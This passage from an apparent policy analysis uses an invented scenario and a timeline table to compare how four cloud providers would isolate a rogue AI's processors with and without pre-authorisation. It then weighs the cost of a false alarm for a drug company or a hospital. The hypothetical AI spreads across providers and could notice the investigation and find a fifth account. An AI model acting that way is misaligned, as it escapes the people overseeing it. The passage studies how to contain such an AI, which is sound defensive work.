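In this invented example, a rogue AI runs on 200 processors at each of four providers. A is the largest, and D is a neocloud with two security staff. They have agreed to isolate the AI's machines from the network at the same moment. Without pre-authorisation, all four start their approvals when A sends its warning. Each company takes six hours on average, and the example uses the average intervals between the four approvals. With pre-authorisation, the providers need no further approval once a signature matches and 30 minutes pass without an innocent explanation.

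| Hours after the alert | Without pre-authorisation | With pre-authorisation |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | A's monitoring flags 200 processors and pages an engineer | The same |
| 0:30 | The engineer is still checking | The engineer can't rule out a rogue AI, so A sends the others a prepared warning |
| 1:00 | The engineer concludes that the threat is real and calls A's lawyers | B and C find matches and report that they are ready, but nobody at D answers |
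| 1:30 | A's lawyers are discussing the warning | All four isolate the machines, D by an automatic system |
| 3:00 | A warns the others, and managers at all four start to consider a cutoff | Staff copy the machines' memory and look for other accounts |
| 4:30 | B approves | A finds a fifth account and isolates it |
| 6:30 | A approves | Staff confirm that the AI is real |
| 9:30 | C approves | Managers discuss whether to close anything larger |
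| 15:30 | D approves | They decide that closing a region isn't necessary |
| 16:00 | All four isolate the machines | Staff begin wiping the machines |

The AI gets 12,800 processor-hours in the first case and 1,200 in the second. In the first case, it also has 14½ more hours to notice the investigation and find a fifth provider.

Now suppose the alert was wrong, and the processors belong to a drug company that has started an unusually large project. Without pre-authorisation, A's lawyers insist on a call to the customer before anyone sends a warning. The company explains the project after two hours, and its machines never stop. With pre-authorisation, all four providers isolate the machines after an hour and a half, and the drug company needs another hour and a half to get them reconnected. At an assumed rent of $3 per processor-hour, the providers owe it refunds of $3,600. The company could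 lose much more than that if it had a deadline that day. If the customer were a hospital, a patient could die during an hour and a half without either its main system or its backup.
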